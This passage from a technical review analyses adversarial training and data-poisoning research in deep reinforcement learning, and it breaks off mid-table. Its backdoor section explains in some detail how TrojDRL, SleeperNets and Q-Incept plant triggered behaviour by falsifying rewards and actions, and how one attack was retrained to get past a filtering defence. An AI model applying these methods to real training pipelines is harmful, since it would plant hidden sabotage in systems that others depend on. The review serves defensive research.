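Halving the sum replaces PPO's probability ratio with its square root. With the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, the true ratio can then vary from 0.64 to 1.44 before clipping removes the incentive to move it further. Averaging also roughly halves the policy gradient, but it does not favour either channel, because the mean, like the sum, weights both heads equally.

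Erdem also describes a built-in penalty on the size of the perturbations, but the published objective contains only PPO's usual terms, none of which depends on perturbation size. If the ASA adversary is better balanced than the naive one, the most likely reason is the link between the heads. Neither the article nor the thesis tests that link separately from the averaging.

### Errors that scale with the reading

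Because observation errors in the ASA-MDP are proportional to the reading, the adversary cannot change a reading of zero. At the strongest setting in the experiments, it multiplies each reading by a factor between 0.75 and 1.25, so it cannot change a reading's sign either. For example, if a pendulum's angle is measured from the vertical, the perturbed angle still shows which way the pendulum is leaning. The error also shrinks as the pendulum approaches the upright position, where balancing it requires accurate readings.

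Where this blind spot lies depends on how the code scales the state. The article gives a range of −1 to 1, whereas the thesis describes running statistics that give each entry a mean of zero. If the adversary acts after the scaling described in the thesis, it cannot move an entry that is at its average value. In both cases, the experiments leave out a common fault, a sensor with a constant offset, which the additive attacks of Zhang and colleagues do cover.

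### Three control tasks

Erdem and Üre used three simulated tasks, each with a maximum score of about 1,000. In PendulumSwingup the agent swings a pendulum upright and balances it, in FingerSpin a robotic finger keeps a hinge turning, and in CheetahRun a two-legged robot runs as fast as it can. Training lasted 200 million steps, or 100 million for FingerSpin. They trained each kind of agent with five random seeds, then tested the median performer over 20 episodes.

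They compared ASA-PPO with agents trained against random noise on both channels, a learned action adversary, a learned observation adversary (ATLA) or the naive mixed adversary. All the networks had two hidden layers and no memory. The ATLA baseline therefore resembles the basic version of ATLA, which did far worse than the version with memory in tests by Zhang and colleagues.

The main comparison used an attack strength on each channel of 0.05, the weakest of five levels, in PendulumSwingup and FingerSpin, and 0.10 in CheetahRun. Each cell in the table gives the score without an attack, then the score against the ASA adversary.

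| Agent trained against | PendulumSwingup | FingerSpin | CheetahRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise on both channels | 759.6 → 193.0 | 873.3 → 14.5 | 826.7 → 518.0 |
| Action adversary | 930.2 → 792.6 | 916.6 → 16.8 | 921.1 → 880.1 |
| Observation adversary | 929.1 → 440.6 | 975.1 → 12.0 | 909.1 → 720.2 |
| ASA adversary (ASA-PPO) | 931.8 → 922.4 | 885.5 → 797.6 | 907.6 → 915.2 |

Mixed training lowered scores little when there was no attack. An undefended agent scored 932.5, 930.9 and 919.2 on the three tasks, and ASA-PPO's only sizeable loss relative to that agent was 45 points on FingerSpin.

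Under attack, ASA-PPO kept about 90% of its score on FingerSpin, while all the other agents in the table failed almost completely. On CheetahRun, ASA-PPO led the action-trained agent by 35 points, or about five standard errors. On PendulumSwingup, it led by 130 points, but this is only about two standard errors because the action-trained agent's scores varied so much. As with the SAJA results, these standard errors don't include variation between training runs.

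Some averages probably combine near-perfect trials with complete failures. When the naive mixed adversary attacked the action-trained agent on PendulumSwingup, the average was 196.8 and the standard deviation was 393.6. The same two figures would result if one trial in five scored 984 and the rest scored zero. The agent may have balanced the pendulum almost perfectly in a few trials and failed to get it upright in the others.

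### Is the ASA adversary balanced?

Erdem and Üre look at which agents each adversary harms to judge how it balances observation and action perturbations. Against the naive adversary, the observation-trained agent outscored the action-trained agent on every task, by 913.2 to 196.8 on PendulumSwingup, 485.5 to 31.0 on FingerSpin and 786.5 to 592.9 on CheetahRun. They infer from this that the naive adversary concentrates on observations.

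By the same reasoning, the ASA adversary favours perturbing actions. Under its attack, the order in the table above reverses, and the action-trained agent scores higher on all three tasks, including by 352 points on PendulumSwingup. Erdem and Üre describe the two agents' scores as more comparable under this attack. That is true of FingerSpin, where both agents had failed, but hardly of PendulumSwingup. They do not report how far each adversary moved each channel, which would show directly which channel it favours.

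### Missing tests

The published scores don't show which kind of mixed training works better against mixed attacks, because each of the two mixed-trained agents was tested only against its own kind of mixed adversary.

| Agent | Against the naive adversary | Against the ASA adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Naive mixed training | 920.4, 877.4, 906.1 | No result |
| ASA-PPO | No result | 922.4, 797.6, 915.2 |

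The scores are for PendulumSwingup, FingerSpin and CheetahRun, in that order. The naive agent's higher score on FingerSpin might mean that it is more robust or that it faced a weaker adversary. The learning curves suggest that the ASA adversary is stronger, since Erdem notes that agents scored higher during training against the naive adversary.

A convincing test would also train a new adversary against each finished agent. Erdem and Üre describe swapping one adversary for another at test time, but not retraining any adversary against a finished agent. They cite earlier research showing that fair tests need attacks adapted to the defence, and that an agent trained against one adversary can fail against another.

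The scores suggest that the mixed test adversaries were weak. On CheetahRun, ASA-PPO scored 915.2 against the mixed adversary, 889.9 against an action-only adversary and 868.1 against an observation-only one. If the caps were the same in all three tests, the mixed adversary could have copied the observation-only attack and held the agent to 868.1 or less. The agent's score against the mixed adversary was even slightly higher than the 907.6 it earned without any attack. The naive agent's results have the same pattern. On PendulumSwingup, it scored 920.4 against its mixed adversary but only 679.0 against an observation-only one.

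Even if the test adversaries were weak, the single-channel defences failed on FingerSpin, because a successful attack proves that an agent is vulnerable, however the attacker found it. Weak adversaries could make ASA-PPO look more robust than it is, though, so its scores are best read as upper limits on how well it would do against a stronger adversary with the same caps.

The single-channel tests are the only ones in which both mixed-trained agents faced the same types of attack.

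| Task | Channel attacked | Naive mixed training | ASA-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PendulumSwingup | Action | 921.3 | 921.5 |
| PendulumSwingup | Observation | 679.0 | 932.2 |
| FingerSpin | Action | 816.7 | 875.4 |
| FingerSpin | Observation | 806.0 | 833.1 |
| CheetahRun | Action | 854.5 | 889.9 |
| CheetahRun | Observation | 832.7 | 868.1 |

ASA-PPO scored clearly higher in five of the six comparisons and tied in the sixth, which is reasonable evidence that its training method is the better of the two, at least for the agents tested. Erdem and Üre's explanation is less convincing. They attribute the naive agent's lower scores to training against an adversary that concentrated on observations, but an agent trained that way should have done well against observation-only attacks. On every task it scored lower against them than against action-only attacks. Observation attacks may be more harmful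 here, as ASA-PPO also scored lower against them on FingerSpin and CheetahRun.

The experiments also don't compare mixed attacks with the simpler alternative of training an agent against an observation adversary in some episodes and an action adversary in others. If that agent did as well as ASA-PPO, the benefit would come from training against attacks on both channels, and perturbing both in the same episode would be unnecessary.

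### Robustness to one channel often fails to carry over

Erdem and Üre took agents trained against action adversaries and tested them against observation adversaries, and vice versa. Because the strength levels of the two channels are not equivalent, they tried every combination of five training levels and five test levels. Performance fell in most cases.

On CheetahRun, agents trained against action attacks probably lost much more under observation attacks than observation-trained agents lost under action attacks. Most of the larger losses exceeded 30%, and the highest was 93.6%, while the smaller ones stayed below about 14%. It isn't entirely clear which losses belong to which agents, because the article describes the baseline in two ways. In the text, it is each agent's own score against its training adversary, but in the figure's caption it is the score of the agent trained for the attack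 in question. The caption's version, used here, is more plausible. Undefended agents coped fairly well with action attacks, so it would be surprising if observation training had made agents do so badly against them.

A few combinations instead showed large improvements, up to 421.5% on FingerSpin. These percentages are misleading, probably because the comparison agent scored very little. Some agents trained against strong observation attacks did badly even against that kind of attack.

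A small control problem shows why robustness might not carry over. Suppose a machine's error halves at every step, and the agent corrects it by subtracting $k$ times the error it observes:

$$s_{t+1} = 0.5\,s_t - k(s_t + d_s) + d_a$$

The adversary can add at most 0.1 each to the observation ($d_s$) and the action ($d_a$). The table gives the largest error the adversary can cause over time.

| Policy | Observation attack | Action attack | Both |
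|---|---|---|---|
| $k = 0$, ignores its sensor | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| $k = 0.5$, corrects the whole error | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

An agent that trains only against observation attacks does best by ignoring its sensor, but it needs the sensor to notice and correct the errors that an action attack causes. Training only against action attacks teaches the agent to rely fully on its sensor, which makes it vulnerable to false readings. With these caps, an agent trained against both attacks would also learn $k = 0.5$. If false readings could be much larger than action errors, it would learn to ignore the sensor.

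### Changes in mass and damping

Neither kind of mixed training prepared the agents for large changes in the environment itself. Erdem and Üre varied the robot's mass in PendulumSwingup and CheetahRun, and the damping in FingerSpin, from a quarter to twice the normal value. Both mixed-trained agents coped moderately well with small changes, but at the extremes their scores fell more sharply than those of the agents with single-channel training.

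Tessler and colleagues had noted that extra weight on a robot resembles an adversary pushing against its movements, so training against action attacks could plausibly have helped. Erdem and Üre suggest that the mixed-trained agents did worse because they faced a larger total perturbation in training, which made them specialise in resisting attacks and left them less able to adapt to new physics. They did not test this by giving the mixed adversary a smaller budget. As a remedy, they propose combining adversarial training with domain randomisation, which varies the physical parameters during training.

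### GRAD and its population of adversaries

A single adversary that learns alongside the agent has a weakness even if it perturbs both channels well. The agent only has to beat the current version of the adversary, and it may forget how to deal with earlier ones. GRAD keeps the earlier ones. It adapts a method from game theory called policy space response oracles (PSRO), which works as follows:

1. Each side starts with a small set of policies. Every agent plays every adversary, and a table records the average returns.
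2. The algorithm computes an equilibrium of this table, which gives each side a probability for each of its policies.
3. A new agent trains against adversaries drawn with those probabilities, and joins the set of agents.
4. A new adversary trains against agents drawn in the same way, and joins the set of adversaries.
5. The new policies fill in the missing entries of the table, and the process repeats until neither side can find a much better reply.

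One adversary in the set may mostly attack observations and another mostly attack actions. If each is dangerous to a different agent, the equilibrium includes both, and the next agent has to cope with both. Training can therefore cover the two channels even if no single adversary balances its attacks between them, whereas ASA-PPO relies on one adversary to find that balance.

Liang and colleagues prove that GRAD reaches an approximate equilibrium if episodes have a fixed length, the number of actions is finite, and each new policy is close to the best reply. The proof works because every round before convergence must add a new deterministic policy, and only finitely many exist. The number of policies can be extremely large, though, and the robots in their experiments have continuous actions, which the proof doesn't cover. Unlike ASA-PPO, GRAD returns a set of agents with a probability for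 each one.

### Attacks that change gradually

GRAD's adversaries face an additional limit. If $p_t$ is the perturbation at step $t$, it must satisfy

$$\|p_t\| \le \epsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad \|p_{t+1} - p_t\| \le \bar\epsilon$$

The first condition is the usual budget. The second makes the attack temporally coupled, meaning it cannot change abruptly from one step to the next. Liang and colleagues give the example of wind, which rarely blows hard from one side and then just as hard from the other a moment later. They usually set $\bar\epsilon = \epsilon/5$, so a full reversal takes at least ten steps. If $\bar\epsilon$ is $2\epsilon$ or more, the second condition has no effect.

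The extra limit can make a learned attack stronger. In tests on WocaR-PPO, a state-of-the-art observation defence, the attack did the most damage at $\bar\epsilon = 0.02$ and became weaker as the limit loosened. Loosening the limit cannot weaken the best possible attack, so the less restricted adversaries had failed to find it. Adding a channel widens the adversary's search, but Liang and colleagues suggest that the limit helps by narrowing it. They also suggest that a steady push in one direction is hard for a robot to resist.

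### One direction for both channels

GRAD's mixed adversary avoids part of this problem by keeping its output small. Sun and colleagues had proposed a hybrid attack in which one learned director guides perturbations on both channels, and GRAD puts the idea into practice. At each step:

1. The director sees the true state and chooses a direction $\hat d_t$ in which to push the agent's behaviour.
2. One function, $g_s$, turns the direction into a false state, $\tilde s_t = g_s(\hat d_t, s_t)$.
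3. The agent responds with an action $a_t$.
4. Another function, $g_a$, turns the same direction into an altered action, $\tilde a_t = g_a(\hat d_t, a_t)$.

The director has to learn only one direction, whichever channels the attack uses, while the ASA adversary has to learn a separate number for every observation entry and every motor. A shared direction should also prevent the two perturbations from cancelling each other out. However, the adversary then can't alter a command in one direction and use the false observation for something else, such as hiding the change.

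The published algorithm is ambiguous, which matters for reproducing it. It computes the agent's action once from the false state and once from the true state, then perturbs the action from the true state. If the code did this, the false observation would not affect the executed action. The most likely explanation is an error in how the written algorithm combines the observation and action algorithms.

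### GRAD's results against mixed attacks

Liang and colleagues tested GRAD on five simulated robots: Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid. They trained each kind of agent with ten seeds, chose the agent with the median robust performance and averaged its returns over 100 episodes. They also trained adversaries from scratch against each finished agent, which makes GRAD's scores under attack more trustworthy than those of ASA-PPO.

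For mixed attacks, GRAD's main baseline is Mixed-ATLA, which alternates between training the agent and training one mixed adversary. Both methods trained against temporally coupled attacks. When the test attacks could change freely from one time step to the next, GRAD had the highest return on all five robots and led by more than 20% on Humanoid. Against temporally coupled mixed attacks, it led by 30% on several robots and by at least 10% on all of them. Without an attack, its returns were similar to the other methods'.

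The population may not account for all of GRAD's improvement. GRAD trained for 10 million steps on the three simpler robots and 20 million on Ant and Humanoid, while the ATLA baselines trained for 2 million or 10 million. A fair test would train an agent against one co-trained adversary for the same number of steps as GRAD. GRAD is also slow to train, taking about 20 hours on one V100 graphics processor for a simpler robot and 40 hours for Ant or Humanoid.

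GRAD's experiments also test something different from those on ASA-PPO. Liang and colleagues trained GRAD separately for the observation, action and mixed tests, each time against the type of attack used in that test. The results show that GRAD can cope with each type of attack when trained against it, but not how an agent trained against mixed attacks would handle a single-channel attack, or whether one trained against a single-channel attack would withstand a mixed one.

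GRAD's results on changes to the robot's body were somewhat more encouraging than ASA-PPO's. With a stiffer leg joint, GRAD's return on Hopper fell from 3,482 to 2,692, while the better of two baselines designed for uncertain transitions scored 2,359. When the researchers restricted one of HalfCheetah's motors, GRAD again did better than those baselines, but its return dropped from 6,047 to 1,369. An agent that resists attacks on observations or actions can therefore still perform poorly after a large change in the transition channel.

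### How strong the training attacks should be

Both projects set the maximum strength of the attacks by hand. GRAD raises its limits gradually over the first half of training, while Erdem and Üre chose their levels in advance and acknowledge that the right balance between channels depends on the task. The choice is difficult because the agent learns little from an attack that is too weak, but one that is too strong can make the task impossible and leave the agent with no useful feedback.

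*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* argues that no single attack strength suits a whole task. It gives the example of a robot that has to cross a narrow bridge. The robot can recover from almost any disturbance in open ground, but the same disturbance on the bridge makes crossing impossible, however long the robot trains. Strong attacks near the bridge are useful if another route exists, because they teach the robot to avoid the bridge, but attacks there have to be weak if the bridge is the only route.

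The proposed rule limits the damage separately for each state and action. Let $Q^*$ be the best achievable return without an attack and $Q^*_{\text{worst}}$ the best achievable return under the worst permitted attack. An attack $\xi$ is acceptable if

$$Q^*_\xi(s,a) \ge Q^*_{\text{worst}}(s,a) + \alpha\big[Q^*(s,a) - Q^*_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big]$$

If these returns are 100 and 20 and $\alpha = 0.6$, an agent that adapts to the attack must still be able to earn at least 68. The current agent may earn much less, so it has room to improve.

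The value of $\alpha$ also controls how cautious the agent becomes. The agent switches to a safer choice roughly when the gain in the worst case exceeds $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times the loss under normal conditions. This threshold is 1.5 times the loss at $\alpha = 0.6$ and about 0.43 times the loss at $\alpha = 0.3$. In a grid world with dangerous cells, an agent that planned for the unrestricted worst case became so cautious that it never went to the goal. With $\alpha = 0.3$, it reached the goal.

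Deep agents can't compute these values exactly, so the method estimates them. A standard attack supplies the direction of the perturbation, and a learned critic predicts the return at different strengths. The algorithm checks 40 strengths and finds the largest that the rule allows. It then draws the strength from a distribution that stays below this limit 99% of the time and has a mean of about 22% of the limit. The occasional stronger attack gives the critic data on what happens beyond the limit.

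The experiments started with a trained HalfCheetah agent and continued its training for 30 million steps under attack, using three seeds. Agents trained at one fixed attack strength did well at that strength but not at much higher or lower ones. Drawing the strength at random gave broader protection. The reward-preserving method did better still, both with and without an attack, and worked best at $\alpha = 0.6$. In tests with other attacks, some agents that specialised in a particular strength slightly outperformed the reward-preserving method at that strength. The researchers chose $\alpha$ and the strength limits by comparing results on the same task, so the method's advantage may be smaller on a new task.

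### Adapting the strength of two attacks at once

The reward-preserving method has not been tried on several channels together. It perturbs only observations in the deep-learning experiments and only transitions in the grid world. For future work, Erdem and Üre suggest adjusting attack strength to the agent's progress, but this alone would not weaken attacks at critical moments such as crossing the bridge.

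The rule is harder to extend to a mixed attack because several combinations of strengths can each be the largest acceptable. In the earlier worked example, the cost of a coordinated attack is $(2|d_s| + |d_a|)^2$. If the rule permits a cost of 0.04, the adversary can perturb the observation by 0.1, the action by 0.2, or the two together by 0.05 and 0.1. All three attacks are at the limit, but they would train the agent for different threats. Checking 40 strengths per channel would also mean comparing 1,600 pairs at every step. The researchers could instead scale both perturbations by one number, but they would then have to choose the ratio between the two perturbations themselves.

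## Experiments that corrupt several parts of the training data

The theorems on poisoning cover finite problems, so the evidence on poisoning deep agents comes from experiments. In some, researchers plant hidden behaviour in an agent while it trains. In others, they corrupt a stored data set and measure how well an agent can still learn from it.

### How one update couples the channels

Many deep agents estimate values with temporal-difference updates. Each update uses one record, made up of a state $s$, an action $a$, a reward $r$ and a next state $s'$:

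$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \beta\big[r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a)\big]$$

The reward and next state set the target, $r + \gamma V(s')$. The state and action determine which estimate moves towards it.

Suppose the step size $\beta$ is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. In some state, the agent correctly values action $a$ at 10 and action $b$ at 6. It takes $a$, receives a reward of 1 and reaches a state worth 10. The target is $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$, so an update on uncorrupted data leaves the value of $a$ at 10.

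| What the record contains | Value of $a$ | Value of $b$ | Lead of $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| A reward of 6 instead of 1 | 12.5 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Action $b$ instead of $a$ | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Both errors | 10 | 10.5 | −0.5 |

The false reward alone makes the agent more confident in the better action, but combined with the false action, it makes the agent prefer the worse one. The false reward alone changes the better action's lead by +2.5 and the false action alone changes it by −2, which would add up to +0.5, but the two together change it by −4.5.

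Errors in the reward and the next state interact less, because they add up in the target. If the next state is replaced with one worth 4 instead of 10, the target falls by 5.4, and inflating the reward by 5.4 cancels the error. The errors interact more if the learner limits the size of its updates, because once one error has reached the limit, a second error in the same direction has no further effect.

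### Backdoors

In a backdoor attack, the agent learns to behave normally until a trigger appears in its observations, such as a small patch in the corner of a game screen, and then to take an action the attacker has chosen. Planting such a backdoor generally requires a mixed attack on observations and rewards, because the agent would not learn to respond to the trigger if the rewards were left unaltered. False rewards without a trigger would change the agent's ordinary behaviour and reveal the attack. After training, the attacker only needs to alter the observations.

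Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) describe *TrojDRL* as the first demonstration of backdoor attacks on deep reinforcement learning agents. They tested two kinds of attacker on six Atari games. The stronger attacker altered observations, actions and rewards, while the weaker one altered only observations and rewards. A targeted attack could succeed by altering 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%. The agents then chose the target action at least 99% of the time when the trigger was visible, and played about as well as normal agents when it was not.

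Tampering with actions added little to the attack in Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle. With the trigger on screen, a normal agent lasted 723 steps on average before losing a life. Agents poisoned through all three channels lasted 24 steps, and agents poisoned without tampering with their actions lasted 26.

Breakout is an easy target, however, because the player can often stand still for several steps without hurting its score. In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) tested harder tasks and found a weakness in TrojDRL's rewards, which are a fixed bonus for the target action and a fixed penalty for any other. They proved that in some environments no fixed amount, however large, can both plant the backdoor and preserve normal behaviour. Their attack adjusts each false reward according to what the agent can expect to earn later, so that those later rewards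 no longer affect its choice when it sees the trigger.

SleeperNets changed only observations and rewards, and it succeeded 100% of the time in all six test environments. The version of TrojDRL without action tampering succeeded 57% to 99.8% of the time. Agents poisoned by SleeperNets kept at least 96.5% of their normal return. In a simulated trading task, the attack altered as little as 0.0006% of the training data. Rathbun and colleagues concluded that a backdoor can succeed without tampering with actions, but they acknowledged that their false rewards can grow without limit.

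### Keeping false rewards within the normal range

Later that year, Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024) returned to that limitation in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*. It matters because many training programs clip or normalise rewards, and a defender can easily flag any reward outside the normal range. In the Atari game Q\*bert, where rewards run from 0 to 1, the earlier attacks produced rewards as high as 6 and as low as −5.

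A simple example shows why these attacks fail when false rewards must stay within the normal range. Action $b$ earns nothing immediately and then 1 at every later step, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ it is worth 99. The target action ends the episode and earns nothing, so a false reward can raise its value only to 1. TrojDRL's stronger attacker also forces the agent to take the target action during training, but this doesn't help because the agent then experiences the action's real outcome.

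The new attack changes the record of what the agent did. The agent takes $b$ and does well, and the attacker then edits the stored episode to show the trigger and the target action. The target action appears to be worth 99, the same as $b$, and a false reward of 1 raises it to 100. The false action removes the future disadvantage, and the false reward breaks the tie. This is similar to the theorem on poisoning rewards and actions together, except that the attacker in the theorem makes the alternatives look bad, whereas this attack makes the target action look good.

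Rathbun and colleagues proved that in an idealised version of this attack, the target action is optimal whenever the trigger is present, and the best policy without the trigger is unchanged. The practical version, Q-Incept, has to estimate which of the agent's actions were good. The table gives the percentage of triggered states in which agents took the target action. Every attack had to keep its rewards within the range observed so far.

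| Task | Share of steps poisoned | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | 0.3% | 100 | 55.6 | 22.5 |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 100 | 0 | 4.4 |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 100 | 11.3 | 13.5 |
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100 | 100 | 99.3 |
| Safety Car | 0.1% | 100 | 87.0 | 54.0 |
| CAGE-2, network defence | 1% | 93.2 | 0.1 | 5.6 |
| Highway Merge | 10% | 61.6 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

The most direct test of whether falsifying actions helps the attacker was on CAGE-2, where Q-Incept's success rate fell from 93% to below 5% when it altered only observations and rewards. The share of data an attacker needs to poison varies greatly between tasks. On Highway Merge, poisoning one step in ten produced the target action only 62% of the time.

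Q-Incept sometimes preserved normal performance less well than the other attacks. In Pacman, agents trained under Q-Incept averaged 583 points without the trigger, compared with about 670 under each of the other two attacks, although scores varied widely between training runs.

### Defences against backdoors

Kiourti and colleagues tried two defences designed for image classifiers. Activation clustering, which looks for groups of inputs that activate the network in unusual ways, failed to separate the poisoned states from the clean ones. Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger from the trained network, came close to finding the real trigger in the targeted attack, where the trigger causes one chosen action, but failed when the trigger caused random actions. Kiourti and colleagues accept that a defender could arguably have detected the targeted attack, so the claim in their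 abstract that existing defences are ineffective is too broad.

Rathbun and colleagues tested state sanitisation as a defence against Q-Incept. It filters unusual patterns out of observations before the agent sees them. With the right setting, it cut the attack's success rate to 18% while the agent still performed well. They then trained the backdoor to respond to what remained of the trigger after filtering. After that, no setting of the filter could stop the attack without ruining the agent's performance.

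These defences look for the trigger or its effect on the network. Q-Incept also leaves a mismatch between the action in the training record and the one the environment executed. A separate log of executed actions, stored where the attacker can't reach it, could expose the change. Rathbun and colleagues recommend isolating training systems from attackers.

SleeperNets and Q-Incept can examine a finished episode before altering it, but they cannot examine future episodes. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (2020) addresses this problem with VA2C-P, an attack on deep policy-gradient learners that needs no prior knowledge of the environment.

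### Corrupting a stored data set

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed data set, without interaction with the environment. In *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) corrupted the observations, actions, rewards and next states in these data sets, then tested the trained agents in a clean environment. Changing the recorded next state corrupts the transition channel, because the agent learns incorrectly where its actions lead.

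Their main experiments corrupted 30% of the records in one of two ways:

- **Random corruption** adds noise of up to one standard deviation to an observation, action or next state. It replaces a reward with a random number between −30 and 30.
- **Adversarial corruption** uses PGD to find nearby observations, actions or next states that a previously trained agent rates as poor. It reverses the sign of a reward.

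*Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used the same kinds of corruption and reported scores for corrupting all four elements together. The table averages its results over HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper. A score of 0 matches a random policy, and 100 matches an expert.

| Method | Random, one element | Random, all four | Adversarial, one element | Adversarial, all four |
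|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 35.5 | 6.0 | 26.6 | 3.3 |
| UWMSG | 27.5 | 8.3 | 17.5 | 5.9 |
| IQL | 43.6 | 20.8 | 33.1 | 15.7 |
| RIQL | 60.0 | 23.3 | 56.2 | 17.3 |
| TRACER | 61.1 | 28.5 | 58.1 | 20.6 |

CQL and IQL are standard offline methods. UWMSG defends against corrupted rewards and next states. RIQL is the defence from the 2023 study, and TRACER is the defence from the 2024 study. TRACER estimates a range of possible values for each action and gives less weight to records that make this range more uncertain.

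Every method did much worse when all four elements were corrupt, but the total amount of corruption was also higher, because each element kept its own 30% rate. The result therefore doesn't show that spreading a fixed amount of corruption does more damage. If the corrupted records are drawn separately for each element, as in the RIQL study's random mixed attack, about 76% of records contain at least one error ($1 - 0.7^4$), but only about 35% contain two or more.

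Good results with one corrupted element also did not carry over fully to corruption of all four. Under random corruption, RIQL led IQL by 16 points when one element was corrupted, but by only 2.5 when all four were. Under adversarial corruption of all four on Walker2d, RIQL scored 9.2 and IQL scored 16.6. In the RIQL study's mixed tests, which corrupted 10% or 20% of each element, RIQL beat IQL and the other baselines by a wide margin. The lower corruption rates in these tests may explain the difference. RIQL's settings may also matter, since its developers tuned them separately for each task and corrupted element. A defender can't do this without knowing what has been corrupted.

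TRACER had the highest average score in all six tests of simultaneous corruption, but some of its leads were tiny. On Hopper under adversarial corruption, it scored 24.8 and RIQL 24.7, each with a standard error of more than 6.

### Whether the losses add up

The published scores allow a rough check for superadditive damage. According to the RIQL study, RIQL lost 17% of its clean score under random corruption of one element and 22% under adversarial corruption. Both figures imply an average clean score of about 72, and the table shows how many points RIQL lost from it.

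| Corruption | Observation | Action | Reward | Next state | Sum | All four together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 32.6 | −0.7 | 1.5 | 14.4 | 47.8 | 48.7 |
| Adversarial | 19.8 | 18.2 | 7.0 | 18.0 | 63.0 | 54.7 |

Under random corruption, the combined loss is almost exactly the sum of the separate losses. Under adversarial corruption, it is smaller than the sum, perhaps because RIQL's score had little room to fall further. Neither result suggests that corrupting several parts together does more damage than the sum of their separate effects. However, a one-point error in the estimated clean score would shift the difference between the combined loss and the sum by three points.

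It also combines runs from two studies. In the 2024 paper, the single-element scores for IQL and RIQL match the 2023 results to the decimal, so they probably come from the earlier runs. This may explain why IQL scored 1.3 on Hopper when only the next states were randomly corrupted, but 25.3 when all four elements were. The second score has a standard error of 15.3, so the difference may also be partly due to chance. TRACER's scores all come from one study, and in all six tests it did worse with all four elements corrupted than with any one of them corrupted.

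The attacks called "adversarial" are also not necessarily the most damaging. On Walker2d, RIQL scored 70.0 after adversarial corruption of observations but only 28.4 after random corruption. The adversarial method looks for observations that an earlier agent rates as poor, which need not be the ones that most mislead a new learner. It also has a separate objective for each element, and none of these objectives makes a false reward coincide with a false action, as happens in the temporal-difference example. Q-Incept does coordinate its changes, so the offline results may understate the damage a deliberate mixed attack could do.

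Theory doesn't settle the question either. Yang and colleagues proved a bound on how much return IQL loses, in which the contributions of the corrupted elements add up under a square root. But with $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound exceeds the largest possible return unless the average corruption, by their measure, is below about 1 in 40,000.

### Defences that work for one element and fail for another

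IQL learns two value estimates and uses the lower one, which makes it cautious about records on which they disagree. The RIQL study found that this helped against most kinds of corruption but did harm when next states were corrupt. False next states occasionally produced extreme targets, and always taking the lower estimate then drove the values further and further down.

RIQL therefore uses a larger group of estimates and takes an adjustable quantile instead of the minimum. It also normalises observations and uses the Huber loss, which limits the influence of extreme targets. When the researchers corrupted 20% of each element, removing any of these three parts lowered the score, and removing the Huber loss lowered it most.

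TRACER's weighting doesn't depend on which element is corrupt, which should make it better suited to mixed corruption. Its developers found that corrupt records produced more uncertainty than clean ones increasingly often as training went on. They compared the averages of 32 corrupt and 32 clean records at a time, so the test shows a difference between groups but not how reliably TRACER can identify a single corrupt record.

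### Learning without temporal-difference targets

Another approach avoids the temporal-difference update altogether. Decision Transformer reads a sequence of states, actions and desired future returns, and predicts the next action as a language model predicts the next word. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, found that it coped well with corrupt data even without a special defence, especially when data were scarce. Their own version, Robust Decision Transformer (RDT), adds three:

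- It randomly drops parts of the network's internal representation of each input during training.
- It gives less weight to actions and rewards that it predicts badly.
- It replaces the most suspicious actions and rewards with its own predictions.

The experiments used small data sets, including 10% of the usual data for Hopper and similar robots and 1% for tasks with a robotic hand. The table gives average scores when one element was corrupted.

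| Method | Random corruption | Adversarial corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the recorded actions | 31.1 | 25.5 |
| RIQL | 29.3 | 30.1 |
| Decision Transformer | 45.1 | 41.7 |
| RDT | 57.8 | 54.3 |

Xu and colleagues also corrupted 30% of the states, actions and rewards together. They stored whole trajectories, so each next state was the following state in the trajectory, not a separate element. RDT did best on every group of tasks. Under adversarial corruption, it scored roughly twice as high as RIQL and the ordinary Decision Transformer on the kitchen and robotic-hand tasks. RIQL improved when its policy used a transformer network, but it still didn't overtake RDT.

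Sequence models still have some links between the channels. The desired return at each step is the sum of all later rewards, so a single false reward late in an episode also changes the desired return at every earlier step. RDT recalculates these returns when it corrects a reward. It doesn't correct states, which have many more entries and are harder to predict.

Xu and colleagues also trained agents on data with random errors in all three elements, then attacked them at test time by perturbing their observations. As the perturbations grew, RDT's performance stayed stable, while that of RIQL and the ordinary Decision Transformer fell sharply. RORL, which was designed to withstand perturbed observations at test time, failed on these tasks because it had learned from corrupt data.

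## Benchmarks that combine disturbances

Robots outside the laboratory rarely face one fault at a time. A worn motor may come with a noisy sensor. A compound shift is several disturbances acting together, whether or not an attacker chose them. Recent test suites can produce compound shifts, so their results give some idea of how agents cope when several channels change at once. Most of the disturbances are random, though, so the results are limited evidence about deliberate attacks.

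### Six sources of disturbance

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes 17 robust and 6 standard algorithms and a set of disturbances for testing them. It groups the disturbances under six sources, which overlap with the four channels.

| Source | Examples | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Changes in gravity, mass or friction; sudden pushes | Transition |
| Observation | Sensor noise or a constant offset | Observation |
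| Action | Motor noise, or a force opposing the agent's command | Action |
| Reward or cost | Noisy feedback during training | Reward |
| Latency | Old observations, late commands or an irregular control rate | Observation, action or transition |
| Semantics | A blurred camera image or a displaced goal | Observation, transition or reward |

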